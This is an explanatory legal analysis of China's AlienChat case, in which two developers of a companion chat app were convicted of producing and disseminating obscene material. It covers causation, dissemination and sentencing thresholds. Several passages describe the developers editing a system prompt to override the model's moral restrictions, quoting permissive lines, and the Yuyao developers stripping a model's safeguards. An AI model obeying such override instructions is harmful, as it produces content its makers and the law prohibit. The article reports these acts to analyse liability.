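# The AlienChat case: two developers convicted in Shanghai over sexual chats with AI companions

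## The app, the arrests and the two judgments

AlienChat (AC) was a Chinese companion app, where people chatted with AI characters for company. Many of its paying users had sexually explicit conversations there, and two of the people who built and ran it received prison sentences as a result. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, gave the final judgment. It sentenced the lead developer to four years and the second defendant to 18 months for producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. The first court, the Xuhui District People's Court, had set the same prison terms in September 2025 but had convicted them only of producing the material.

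Neither court appears to have published its judgment. Journalists have seen and quoted the first one, and the reported figures for users, money and chats come from it. News of the final judgment came from people close to the defendants. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, a report for The Beijing News, attributes it to a defendant's family. Zhou Xiaoyang, the lead developer's lawyer, gave the same offence and prison terms in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (扬子晚报, 2026), from the Yangtse Evening Post. The outcome is therefore well established, but the appeal court's reasons are not yet public, and almost everything reported about its hearings comes from Zhou, who was arguing for one side. Newspapers also disguise the defendants' names differently, so the lead developer is Wang in most reports and Liu in at least one.

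### How AlienChat worked and earned money

A companion app sells conversation, whereas a general chatbot answers questions and carries out tasks. The user picks a character with a name, a temperament and a backstory, and talks to it as if it were a friend, a partner or a figure from a novel. In the China Daily article *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*, Cao (2026) describes a product from a Shanghai-based company that promised young people intimacy, companionship and emotional support.

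The company connected the app to an overseas large language model made by another firm. Such a model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The company added its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that shape every reply to every user. An app of this kind typically sends the model the system prompt, the character's description, the conversation so far and the user's new message, in that order, and shows the reply as the character's. Users normally don't see the instructions sent with their messages. By editing the system prompt, a developer can change the behaviour of every character at once, without retraining the model or getting help from the firm that made it.

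According to 扬子晚报's summary of the first judgment, the two defendants and others began developing an app that could output obscene content in May 2023. They wrote and revised the system prompt until it overcame the model's moral restrictions and the model could produce such content continuously. The lead developer disputes that purpose. Zhou told Cao that the edits were meant to make the AI livelier and better at companionship. The app went on sale through app platforms in June 2023 without the safety assessment and filing that the first court ruled compulsory.

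The app's income came from membership fees. The operators also ranked characters by popularity and rewarded the authors who wrote them, and the first court treated both practices as ways of drawing more people into the chats. The ranking would steer newcomers to characters that others already liked, and the rewards would give authors a reason to supply more of them. The press accounts do not record which characters led the ranking, so any estimate of how much these practices added to the sexual content is a guess.

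By the time of the arrests, AC had about 116,000 registered users, of whom about 24,000 had paid. The company had collected 3.63 million yuan, which Cao converts to about $520,000. That is an average of about 150 yuan, or a little over $20, per paying user over about ten months. This was revenue, from which the company presumably had to pay for the foreign model. The news reports do not include the defendants' own earnings.

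### The arrests and the police sample

In April 2024, after a user reported the app, police arrested both defendants and the service shut down. Users and characters had exchanged more than four million chat segments, according to the first court's figures in 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report on the NetEase portal. The evidence of what they wrote therefore rests on a random sample of 12,495 segments from 150 paying users, appraised by the Xuhui branch of the Shanghai police. The appraisal classed 3,618 segments (29%) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users (94%).

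A user was counted among the 141, or 94% of the sample, if at least one segment of their chats was obscene. The 29% is the share of all 12,495 sampled segments that were obscene. If the sample was random, 150 people are enough to establish that the great majority of paying users had at least one obscene exchange, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The 29% is less precise than the number of segments suggests, because they came from only 150 people and a few heavy users could change the figure considerably.

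The sample also does not cover the roughly 92,000 registered users who never paid, whose chats may have been similar or quite different. It would be a mistake to apply the 29% to all four million segments and conclude that more than a million were obscene.

Cao writes that the first court's test was whether content explicitly depicts sexual acts or graphically promotes pornography. How the police judged the segments is harder to assess, because the press accounts do not describe how many examiners there were, how they settled doubtful cases, or whether anyone outside the police repeated the review. They also do not define a segment, which could be one reply or a whole evening's conversation. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, whose reporters saw court documents, calls the same units "chats". The definition affects the count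 of 3,618, because splitting the same text more finely would produce a larger number.

### Article 363 and the first judgment

The case centred on Article 363 of China's Criminal Law, which punishes anyone who produces, copies, publishes, sells or disseminates obscene material for profit. Any one of these acts is enough for a conviction, and a court that finds more than one proved names them all in a single offence and imposes a single sentence. Police and prosecutors had gone back and forth over the right charge. The developers were indicted for disseminating obscene material, but the first court convicted them of producing it instead.

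Article 363 has three sentencing bands:

| Circumstances | Custody | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to three years in prison, or a lighter measure (short-term detention or supervision in the community) | Fine |
| Serious | Three to ten years | Fine |
| Especially serious | Ten years or more, or life | Fine or confiscation of property |

The choice of sentencing band depends heavily on quantities. In *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, an article for the business news service Yicai, Zhang (2026) reports that the first court found the number of obscene items, the number of members and the proceeds were all far above the threshold for a crime. The lead developer's four-year sentence is near the bottom of the middle band. The second defendant's 18 months fit the lowest band, but a court can also reach such a term from the middle band by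 treating a defendant as an accessory, for whom Chinese law requires a lighter or reduced sentence, or none.

The two developers almost certainly received fines as well, because every sentencing band carries a financial penalty. The newspapers give only the prison terms. OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, mentions fines but gives no amounts. The entry is weak evidence because software wrote the summary and the text beside it refers to the conviction of a user. Such a conviction is hard to reconcile with the South China Morning Post's report, in which Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questioned why the developers should be held responsible for the text when the users faced no charges.

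### The appeal

Both defendants appealed. On 12 January 2026 The Beijing News published a long report on the case under a headline about who had really produced the obscene text, and a public debate followed. The appeal court held its first hearing on 14 January.

That hearing did not reach closing arguments. According to Zhou, the dispute was over what had caused the obscene replies and how much the system prompt had contributed to them. He asked for testimony from AI experts and for an experiment to test whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. Zhou told reporters that the judges were open to expert testimony but wanted to check the experts' standing first. 刘 reports, citing the defence, that the judges also thought closing arguments could begin only after both sides had presented and challenged all the evidence. They adjourned without setting a date. *China's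 first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the court was still considering whether to appoint recognised experts.

The appeal court heard expert testimony at the second hearing, on 21 May, before the closing arguments, and again gave no verdict that day. Zhou told Southern Metropolis Daily that the court had found the expert itself and that the testimony dealt mainly with technical matters, such as whether the large model had obvious defects. The point was of some use to the defence, which had argued that foreign models of the time easily produced pornographic replies. But 网易 did not report what the expert concluded or whether anyone ran the experiment Zhou had asked for. Until the appeal court publishes its reasons, nobody outside the courtroom can tell how much the testimony affected the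 result.

The court announced its judgment on the morning of 3 December, more than six months later. It widened the offence but left the sentences unchanged, at least partly because of Chinese procedure. When only the defendants appeal, the higher court may correct the name of the offence but may not increase the sentence, and the newspapers mention no appeal by the prosecution. The unchanged sentences are therefore poor evidence of how seriously the judges viewed the dissemination they added to the offence.

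The judgment may have changed little in practice for the second defendant. Chinese law credits each day in custody before judgment against a prison term, so a person held since April 2024 would have served 18 months by October 2025, over a year before the appeal ended. Press reports do not make clear whether the second defendant was in custody all that time.

### In what sense it was a first

Most Chinese reports present AC as the country's first criminal case against an AI service provider over obscene content. MLex calls it more broadly "China's first criminal case involving AI-generated obscene content", which seems to be wrong. King of Computer Media's *China’s first case of using AI to write pornographic novels for profit* (2025) describes an earlier conviction in Hubei province. A defendant surnamed Ke had used AI tools between November 2022 and March 2023 to write dozens of erotic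 novels, sold them for 15 to 30 yuan each, and earned about 20,000 yuan. Ke was sentenced to ten months in prison and fined 5,000 yuan for producing, selling and disseminating obscene material for profit. Some details may be unreliable, because the account comes from a Taiwanese technology blog rather than a court or a major newspaper, and it names the city as "Dazhi", presumably a mistake for Daye.

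Even if every detail is right, the Hubei case gave the Shanghai judges little guidance. Ke made and sold finished texts, as pornographers did before AI, and only the writing tool was new. AC's defendants sold access to a system, and the texts arose in its conversations with customers. Zhou said there was no comparable case to consult. An analyst who spoke anonymously to the South China Morning Post found no precedent involving AI and pornography in legal databases. Such databases are incomplete, and her search evidently missed Ke's case.

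At least one other case against a provider reached a final judgment before AC's. Legal Daily (法治日报) reported in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) that a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, had convicted six developers of producing obscene material for profit. Their service, which opened on an overseas platform in January 2025, sold erotic chat and, for extra credits, pictures to go with it. Police had caught all six by September 2025, the same month the first court in Shanghai convicted AC's developers. None of the six appealed, and their convictions were in force when the report appeared on 12 November 2026, three weeks before AC's case ended. They had taken about 170,000 yuan, roughly a twentieth of AC's fees, and were fined and sentenced to between three years and one month and three years and ten months in prison.

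## Whether the developers or the users made the obscene text

Article 363 punishes a person who produces obscene material for profit, but on AC a foreign model wrote the replies, using text from both the developers and the users. The charge changed several times. 刘 reports that the police opened the case as illegal use of an information network and detained the lead developer for producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating obscene material, as well as for the network offence. The police then dropped the disseminating charge when they sent the file to the prosecutors, who indicted for disseminating alone.

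### The first court's case

The court's main evidence was the system prompt. According to Zhang, it contained the phrases "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law", which the court took as proof of intent. That is a reasonable inference, since people seldom give written permission for something they don't want. Zhou, the lead developer's lawyer, gave the South China Morning Post a line from the prompt in which such content was "expected", a stronger word than "allowed". The same line covered graphic violence and dark topics, so it could also be read as general permission for adult fiction. Even that reading would not clear the developers, because Chinese criminal law counts a result as intended if the offender either wanted it or knew it would follow and let it happen.

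Cao writes that the court also found, on the evidence it cited, that the model would not have kept generating obscene content without repeated changes to the system prompt. Investigators concluded that the developers made those changes to help sexual conversations with users go smoothly, not to improve performance. The press accounts do not describe the evidence for this conclusion. Dated drafts or messages between colleagues would make it strong, but if it rests only on the wording of the prompt, it adds little to the phrases already quoted.

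AC's review process covered only the characters' backgrounds. Nobody substantively checked what users typed or what the characters replied. Failing to check a text is a weak basis for calling someone its maker. The failure matters more as evidence of intent, because the developers saw a need for review but left out the conversations, where the obscene text appeared.

Finally, the court cited the 2023 Measures, China's general rules for generative AI services. Their Article 9 gives a service provider the legal responsibilities of a producer of online content, and the court held that AC's operators bore that responsibility for what the characters wrote. This weakens the excuse that another firm's model was the author, but it does not settle the criminal charge. English translations use "produce" for both laws, but the Chinese text of the Measures uses *shengchanzhe* (producer) and Article 363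 uses *zhizuo* (to make). The internet regulator's 2020 rules on online content link the two terms by defining a content producer as someone who makes (*zhizuo*), copies or publishes content. Even so, Article 9 applies to every provider, including one that worked hard to prevent obscene replies, while a conviction under Article 363 also requires an intentional act by the defendants. The court relied on the prompt to establish both the act and the intention.

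Zhou objected that AC was already running when the government issued the Measures in July 2023. The court answered that the defendants worked in the industry and knew about the Measures. The Measures took effect about eight months before the arrests and applied for most of the time the app was running. The South China Morning Post's report wrongly places them four months after the arrests, which would have made the court's use of them retroactive.

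### The defence's case

Zhou's explanation for the edits, that the lead developer wanted livelier characters, is commercially plausible. A cautious model may refuse to write a kiss, a quarrel or a battle, and each refusal spoils the fiction the user is paying for. This would explain why the prompt mentioned violence and dark topics, but it is less convincing as a reason for naming explicit sexual content and setting aside the law.

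The defence also blamed the foreign models of the time, which it said were prone to pornographic responses, and Zhou told the South China Morning Post that technical experts supported this. The first court described the developers as having trained AC into a tool for obscene output, but they edited a system prompt, which is not training in the technical sense because it doesn't change the model's internal parameters. Any ability the model had to write sexual scenes came from the firm that built it.

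Zhang reports that users' testimony showed they had actively induced the obscene content. They had little to gain by admitting this, so the testimony deserves some weight. It also fits how a companion app works, because the user chooses the character, begins the scene and decides whether to continue. Under the same system prompt, a user could instead talk about a bad day at work.

These arguments help the defence on causation, but the point about the models weakens its case on intent. It is hard for developers to claim surprise if they know that a model readily produces sexual text, tell it that explicit content is acceptable and leave its replies unchecked. A stronger defence would be that the lead developer learned of the problem late or underestimated it. The press accounts do not report whether Zhou argued this.

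### Helping users who committed no crime

Law professor Yan Erpeng told The Beijing News that the developers had supplied only a tool and at most helped users generate pornographic content, according to the South China Morning Post. Yan also asked why the developers should answer for the text when the users faced no charges.

The objection draws on the criminal law principle that an accessory's guilt normally derives from the main actor's crime. Someone who lends a ladder to a burglar is guilty because there is a burglary. Chinese law defines a joint crime as an intentional crime that two or more people commit together, and an accessory as someone who plays a secondary or supporting part in it. If the main actor has committed no crime, there is no crime for the helper to be an accessory to.

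AC's users do not seem to have committed the offence, because Article 363 requires a profit motive and they were paying for the chats. This differs from a case in which prosecutors decline to charge someone who has broken the law, where a helper can still be guilty. If the developers had only helped the users, they could hardly be accessories to producing obscene material for profit.

China also has an offence of knowingly assisting other people's crimes online, but it too depends on someone else's conviction. The police began with a charge that does not, illegal use of an information network, which covers setting up a site or a messaging group for certain illegal activities. However, its maximum sentence is three years, a year less than the lead developer received. To convict under Article 363, the court had to find that the developers themselves made the obscene text.

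Other Chinese cases give Yan some support, because they hold users of AI tools responsible for the results. 中国新闻周刊's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026) describes seven people in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, who used image generators to make obscene pictures of characters from Chinese comics and animation. They sold more than 130,000 pictures for about 160,000 yuan. On 26 October 2026 a court gave them suspended sentences of eight months to two years for producing, copying, selling and disseminating obscene material for profit. The account mentions no charges against the makers of the software. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) covers a civil case in which a Beijing court ordered a user to apologise and pay compensation for AI-generated videos that made false claims about a dead livestreaming host.

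In both cases, though, the user distributed the finished work. One of the Jinhua defendants let fans vote on which character to depict, generated and refined images until they were good enough, and sold them in sets. The Beijing user published the videos. AC's customers mostly wrote for themselves, and the money went to the developers. The Jinhua and Beijing cases show that a user can be the maker of AI output, but they do not rule out that the developer is also a maker.

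### What the prompt caused

The two sides used different ideas of cause. A condition is *necessary* if the result would not have happened without it. It is *sufficient* if it brings about the result regardless of other circumstances. A person has *control* over the result if they can make it more or less likely, or stop it.

The first court found that the repeated changes were necessary, because the model would not have produced obscene text continuously without them. 扬子晚报's summary of the judgment is consistent with this, since it describes the changes as having made continuous obscene output *possible* (可能). The experiment Zhou asked for, on whether the same prompts would *necessarily* lead to pornographic content, would instead test whether the prompts were sufficient. If the same system prompt sometimes led to innocent conversation, the experiment would show that the prompt was not enough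 by itself, but not what the model would have done without the changes.

The police sample was in effect already enough to answer the defence's question. About 71% of the sampled segments were not obscene, so the prompt did not turn every exchange into pornography. But criminal law seldom requires an act to be sufficient on its own to cause the harm, because almost every harmful act also depends on other conditions.

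A better experiment would vary both the system prompt and the user's behaviour. Testers would run the model with the prompt from before the disputed changes and with the altered version. They would test each version with a neutral user, who talks about everyday matters, and a leading user, who steers towards sex. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so each of the four combinations would need many long conversations. Examiners who did not know which prompt was in use would then count the obscene replies.

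| System prompt | Neutral user | Leading user |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Frequent obscene replies would show that the model produced them unprompted, as the defence suggests. Few would show that it needed some push. | Frequent obscene replies would undermine the court's finding, because users could get them without the changes. Few would support it. |
| Altered | Frequent obscene replies would show that the prompt was close to sufficient. Few would show that users also had to steer. | Frequent obscene replies would prove little alone, because either the prompt or the user could be the cause. Few would cast doubt on the whole case against the prompt. |

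The test has to include the original prompt, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that with the altered prompt, 2% of replies to neutral users and 60% of replies to leading users are obscene. Testers who tried only that prompt would conclude that it did not always lead to pornography. If leading users get obscene replies 5% of the time with the original prompt, the changes multiplied the rate by twelve, and the court was right that they mattered. If the original figure is 55%, the changes made little difference, and the model and the users explain most of the result. The defence's experiment would produce the same result in both cases.

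Zhou may have meant something broader. 网易 quotes him as saying only that experiments could verify the relationship between prompts and results, which would include a comparison of this kind. The expert testimony at the second appeal hearing, on whether the model had obvious defects, is mainly relevant to how the model behaved with the original prompt. An occasional sexual reply with that prompt would not refute the first court's finding, which was about *continuous* output. The defence would need to show that the unaltered app could regularly sustain such conversations.

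The test could be difficult to run years later because firms retire models, and the version that AC used in 2023 may no longer be available. The app's records might be a substitute. If investigators had the date of each prompt change, they could compare the share of obscene segments just before and just after it. A sharp rise after a change would support the court's view, although a sudden arrival of new users could produce a similar pattern.

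Even a clear finding of necessity would not single out the developers, because the foreign model and, for many of the chats, the users' messages were necessary too. Control is more useful for deciding who should answer for the result. A user could steer one conversation, while the developers could steer all of them through the system prompt and could have screened the replies before users saw them. The developers had a great deal of influence over what kinds of reply were possible, though they did not choose the words of any particular reply. Zhou answered that this is a lot to demand of a start-up, especially one that did not develop the base model.

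Another Chinese court was more sympathetic to developers on this point. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, reported on a civil suit by a user named Liang, who sought nearly 10,000 yuan from an AI developer over false information from its system. The court rejected the claim. It said developers have limited ability to control AI responses and that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, could hinder innovation. The two rulings are compatible because a developer may be unable to guarantee that any one answer is true and still be able to make sexual answers much more common. The AC prosecution also depended on intent, which strict liability does not require.

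### The Yuyao judgment

The Yuyao court faced much the same dispute, with less sympathetic defendants, when it convicted six developers of an erotic chat and picture service. According to 法治日报, a former AI programmer at a large games company, surnamed Zheng, came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build one for profit. Zheng and five others changed the system prompt of an existing model, removed its safeguards against sexual content and added picture generation.

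The service produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Examiners classed more than 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 still images (at least 72%) as obscene, along with more than 5,000 of the animated images. The court had ruled by mid-September 2026 and sentenced all six defendants to more than three years in prison.

The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. A Beijing Youth Daily commentary, *“越狱”AI大模型造黄，研发人员获刑冤不冤？* (2026), called this their most favourable argument. The court rejected it, reasoning that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built. It held that the defendants had substantive control over the output and that their conduct was a direct cause of the obscene content.

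Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, defined "producing" in criminal law as expressing particular ideas or feelings in obscene material through conception, design or arrangement. People used to do this by writing or editing the material themselves. Zhu argued that the law should adapt now that AI generates it, and that the defendants had turned a general-purpose model into a dedicated tool for obscene output.

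This answers part of Yan's objection. If the developers themselves made the obscene text, their guilt does not depend on the users', so there is no missing main offender. The profit requirement in Article 363 also explains why a court can convict the people who sell such a service without convicting its customers.

The argument about the framework is weaker. Everyone who uses software acts within a framework that someone else built, but nobody would call the maker of a word processor the author of a novel written with it. It is also not obvious that a cause is "direct" when the result depends on another adult's free choice. The Yuyao ruling is persuasive because Zheng's group set out to sell pornography and adapted the model for that purpose, so customers who chose to generate it were using the service as intended.

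The ruling applies to AC only to the extent that the same is true of AC. Yuyao's 72% is not directly comparable to AC's 29%, because the Yuyao figure is a share of pictures that users ordered, while the AC figure is a share of chat segments, which would include greetings and small talk even on a pornographic service. But AC's developers sold companionship, and the lead developer denies wanting a pornographic product. If the first court was right about why they changed the prompt, AC resembles the Yuyao service, and Yan's description of AC as a tool fails. If Zhou is right, the developers look more like careless suppliers, and the case that they made the text is much weaker.

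## Whether private chats can be dissemination, and how harm was measured

Making obscene material and disseminating it are different acts, and the case against the lead developer moved between them, as the stages that 刘 lists show:

| Stage | Producing | Disseminating | Illegal use of an information network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police open the case | | | Yes |
| Police detain the lead developer | Yes | | |
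| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police send the file to prosecutors | Yes | | Yes |
| Prosecutors indict | | Yes | |
| First court convicts | Yes | | |
| Appeal court convicts | Yes | Yes | |

Apart from the network offence, the final judgment returned to the combination on which prosecutors had approved the arrest more than two years earlier.

A Chinese court may convict defendants of a different offence from the one in the indictment if the facts support it. This allowed the first court to replace disseminating with producing. The appeal court had an easier task because both acts fall under the single offence in Article 363. The defendants also had little reason to be surprised, since prosecutors had accused them of disseminating from the indictment onwards.

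Zhou, the lead developer's lawyer, told 扬子晚报 that the change was slight. It did not affect the prison terms, but it is more significant legally because, as Zhang reports, the first court had accepted that the chats lacked the characteristics of dissemination. The appeal court, whose reasons are not public, either disagreed or found dissemination in something other than the chats.

Since the prosecution apparently did not appeal, the court could not lengthen the prison terms. If the judges had thought four years far too light, they would have had to let the judgment take effect and leave any increase to a separate retrial. They could have shortened the terms but did not, so whatever they thought of the dissemination, they evidently did not find the original sentences too harsh.

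### One reader for each text

AC's chats consisted of millions of segments, and each went to a single customer who had helped to write it. In a typical dissemination case, by contrast, someone uploads a film and thousands of people watch it.

The service as a whole looks less private. If a ghostwriter wrote a different erotic letter for each of 24,000 clients, each letter would have only one reader, but the business would supply erotic writing to anyone who paid. That would be dissemination if the term means supplying the public with a kind of material, but not if it means spreading a particular text.

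Whether private chats count as dissemination also depends on who made the text. If the developers made it, the company delivered obscene material to thousands of users. If the user was the author, the app was closer to an interactive private notebook, and it is odd to say that the company disseminated a text to the person who wrote it. The defence's arguments about authorship were therefore relevant to both acts in the final conviction.

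Some of AC's content reached many users, because users chatted with the same characters. Zhang describes the popularity rankings and author rewards as a way to expand dissemination. An obscene character description offered to everyone would be an ordinary case of dissemination, but the press accounts do not mention one. Character backgrounds were the only part of the app the company reviewed, and the reported police sample consists of chats.

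Cao writes that the first court ruled that the software itself was obscene material. If so, dissemination would be easy to prove, because the company distributed the same software to 116,000 people. However, 刘 and 扬子晚报 both identify the chats as the obscene items. The police also counted chat segments, which would make little sense if the obscene item were the program.

Article 363 also covers selling, which can involve a single buyer and so avoids the question of an audience. None of the charges 刘 lists included selling, although the users paid. One difficulty may have been that they paid for a membership covering conversations of every kind rather than for particular obscene texts.

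### The dispute over harm

Zhou told the South China Morning Post that the chats were one-on-one, that nobody had shared them publicly and that the users had steered them. "So, did this harm the users in any way?" he asked. He argued that the extent of the social damage was an important factor in sentencing but difficult to establish here. He said that the authorities should have used warnings or suggested corrections instead of criminal law in such a new field.

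The first court agreed that the chats did not spread but still found serious social harm. Chinese law does not require that a user be harmed. Article 363 is in the Criminal Law's chapter on disrupting the order of social administration. An unnamed analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post argued that even if the chats were private, a model designed to generate explicit content for its users "disrupts the order of social administration and poses a danger to society".

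This is a good answer to Zhou's question as a defence against conviction. It is less useful for deciding the sentence, because it does not explain how much disorder a private conversation causes. The first court pointed to the number of obscene items, the number of members and the income. Those figures measure the size of the business, but they measure harm only if one assumes that each obscene chat caused some harm.

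Two legal experts gave Cao reasons for that assumption. Xu Hao, a lawyer at a Beijing firm, said that one-on-one chats may seem private but the underlying models and platforms are public. He said a provider that does not check its content can harm users' physical and mental health, especially that of minors. He added that AI-generated content can spread on a much larger scale than traditional obscene material.

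Xu's point about minors would be the most serious if the facts supported it. AC was marketed to young people, but the press accounts do not give the users' ages or report that the court found any minors among them. His point about scale also describes a risk more than something that happened in this case, since the chats stayed between the user and the app.

Zhu Wei, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Cao that the software had created the conditions for generating illegal content on a large scale. In his view, pornographic behaviour in private chats stops being a private matter when an uncontrolled, profit-driven platform amplifies it.

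Scale alone cannot support this argument. A telephone company carries many private sexual conversations for profit, but few people would say it disseminates pornography. AC differs because its system supplied half of each conversation and its developers had told the model that explicit content was acceptable. Zhu Wei's argument is convincing for a company that encourages obscene replies and earns money from them, but much weaker for one that only provides a place to talk.

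### Private messages between people

A similar argument broke out in December 2025 over messages between people. China had revised its Law on Penalties for Administration of Public Security, which covers misconduct too minor for the criminal courts, with effect from 1 January 2026. *Experts: Punishments law misinterpreted*, a China Daily article (Yang, 2025), describes public alarm at media reports that even sending an indecent photo in a private chat could lead to a penalty. The law punishes disseminating obscene content through information networks, telephones or other communication tools with 10 to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 5,000 yuan. Minor cases can bring up to five days' detention or a fine of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan.

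Ji Ying, an associate professor of law in Beijing, told Yang that the reports were wrong. The old law already banned spreading obscene content by computer network or telephone, and the revision only removed the word "computer" to cover newer channels. She said the targets were mass distribution, sharing in groups and sending material to minors, and that punishing one-on-one exchanges between relatives or friends would contradict the law's purpose.

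But Ji also acknowledged that the provision does not distinguish public dissemination from private communication or make explicit exceptions, so couples and friends rely on the law's purpose and on restraint in enforcing it for protection. On the wording alone, sending something to one person might count as dissemination. That gives some support to applying the word to AC, although the public security law is a separate statute and did not govern the case.

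Ji's account of the law's purpose helps the defence more, because AC's chats involved no group and no mass distribution of any one text. The prosecution could reply that a company selling to strangers has little in common with relatives and friends.

Zhu Wei also commented on this dispute and dismissed the public's fears. He told Yang that treating private communications as unlawful would be hard to enforce, because officials need investigation documents or warrants to access data on personal devices. Both his positions are consistent if what matters is whether a business profits from the content. The obstacle he described was also smaller in AC's case, where police could examine thousands of chats from one service without searching each user's phone.

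### What the sentencing thresholds imply

In September 2004, China's highest court and its national prosecutors' office set fixed legal thresholds for the quantities that the first court cited. They did so in a judicial interpretation, which is a binding instruction on how to apply a law. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2004), lists the interpretation as still valid.

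Under Article 1 of the interpretation, 200 obscene electronic publications, pictures, articles or text messages are enough for a conviction under Article 363, as are 200 registered members or 10,000 yuan in illegal income. Article 2 makes the circumstances "serious" at five times any of these figures and "especially serious" at 25 times. The interpretation is much older than AI companions, but a chat segment is closest to an article or a text message, so the 200-item threshold is the natural one to use.

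A second interpretation followed in 2010. According to the South China Morning Post's *New guildelines for child porn on internet and texts*, it lowered the thresholds for pornography involving children under 14 to 10 videos or 100 messages and affirmed the 2004 figures for everything else. The press accounts do not suggest that AC's case involved pornography of children under 14, so the 2004 figures apply.

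| Measure | AC's figure | Threshold | Multiple | Sentencing band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene segments in the police sample | 3,618 | 200 | 18 | Three to ten years |
| Paying members | About 24,000 | 200 | 120 | Ten years or more, or life |
| All registered users | About 116,000 | 200 | 580 | Ten years or more, or life |
| Membership fees | 3.63 million yuan | 10,000 yuan | 363 | Ten years or more, or life |

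The item and income thresholds can apply to producing, but the membership threshold covers only publishing, selling and disseminating. The first court reportedly cited the number of members, although the membership threshold did not strictly fit its conviction for producing alone. That threshold does fit the offence in the final judgment.

The item count falls in the middle band only because the police sample was small. The top band begins at 5,000 items, and the 150 sampled users averaged 24 obscene segments each, so a sample of about 210 users would have reached it at the same rate. 网易 reported a total of more than four million segments across the whole service, so the count would have reached 5,000 if one segment in every 800 were obscene.

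A different definition of a segment could instead lower the count. The threshold was written for separate articles and messages and works badly for a continuous conversation. If a court treated every four segments as one item, the count would fall to about 900, in the lowest band. If it treated all the obscene text from one user as a single item, the sample would contain 141 items, too few for a conviction on that measure.

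Income is a more reliable measure. A court might reasonably exclude the fees that paid for innocent conversation, but it would have to exclude about 93% of AC's fees to bring the case below the top band, which begins at 250,000 yuan.

Applied literally, the income threshold alone required a sentence of at least ten years, but the lead developer received four. A Chinese court can sentence below a band's minimum only if the law recognises a mitigating factor or the Supreme People's Court approves. Zhou told the South China Morning Post that his client had pleaded not guilty, which makes the usual leniency for accepting guilt unlikely. More likely, the first court treated the circumstances as serious, in line with the sampled items, and did not set the band by income.

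Four years is lenient even within the middle band. No rule requires sentences to rise evenly with the number of items, but if they did, 18 times the threshold would mean about seven and a half years.

The calculation also helps explain the second defendant's 18-month sentence. The business as a whole was above the lowest sentencing band on every measure, so the court probably reduced this sentence because the defendant was an accessory.

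### Discounting what a machine can multiply

The Yuyao court also gave much lighter sentences than its item count implied. Examiners found more than 9,000 obscene still images in a sample, at least 45 times the threshold and well into the top band. Yet 法治日报 reports that the court found the circumstances "serious", the middle category, and no defendant received four years or more. The income, at 17 times the threshold, does fit the middle band. The Jinhua defendants had a similar income and far more pictures than the top band requires, but they received only suspended sentences.

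Zhu Zhanglin, the Yuyao judge, told 法治日报 that numbers should carry less weight in such cases because AI can produce material in bulk at a click. Zhu said courts should reasonably reduce counts that the technology has inflated, and consider how widely the material spread, how likely it was to spread further and what harm it actually did. Zhu also wanted courts to distinguish bulk generation from generation on request, and public dissemination from closed interaction, while still punishing mass generation and wide distribution severely.

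AC would benefit from both distinctions, because its chats were generated on request and stayed within a closed exchange. The numbers are also a strong reason for a discount. Nine customers who each produced the sample's average of 24 obscene segments would be enough to make the operator criminally liable, and 42 would put the operator in the middle band. In 2004, someone with 200 obscene articles to distribute had usually written or collected them one by one.

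The same reasoning does not reduce the income figure, since customers did pay 3.63 million yuan. The income threshold is open to a different objection, because it has stayed at 10,000 yuan since 2004 while Chinese incomes have risen several times over. The sentences were hardly proportional to income. AC took in far more than the Yuyao service, but its lead developer's term was only two months longer than the longest in the Yuyao case.

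In 2017 China's highest court and national prosecutors' office issued a reply on obscene files in cloud storage, where one person can easily copy and share a huge collection. They told courts to consider how far the files had spread, the illegal income, the offender's record and whether minors were involved, as well as the number of files. The reply does not cover companion apps. If a court applied the same factors to AC, the income would support a heavier sentence, although the chats were closed to other people, which would support a lighter one.

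## What the case means for developers under China's rules

Article 363 has been in the Criminal Law since 1997 and covers obscene material whatever technology produces it. The 2023 Measures regulate generative AI as a business, and a provider can break them without committing a crime. The first court relied on both, so its judgment also matters to developers who do not intend to sell pornography.

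### What the 2023 Measures require

Zhou, the lead developer's lawyer, stressed that the start-up had not developed the base model, but the Measures make no exception for that. Article 22 of the official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service. A small company that rents a foreign model therefore has the same basic duties as a firm that trains its own.

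Article 4 bans generating obscene content and applies to both users and providers. If illegal content appears anyway, Article 14 requires the provider to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, fix the fault through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. A provider that finds people using the service for illegal activity must warn them, restrict their access or cut them off, and must also keep records and report the activity.

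The Article 14 duties begin when the provider discovers the problem. AC's operators never checked the conversations, so they could say they had discovered nothing. That defense would not help them under Article 4, which applies whether or not the provider checks.

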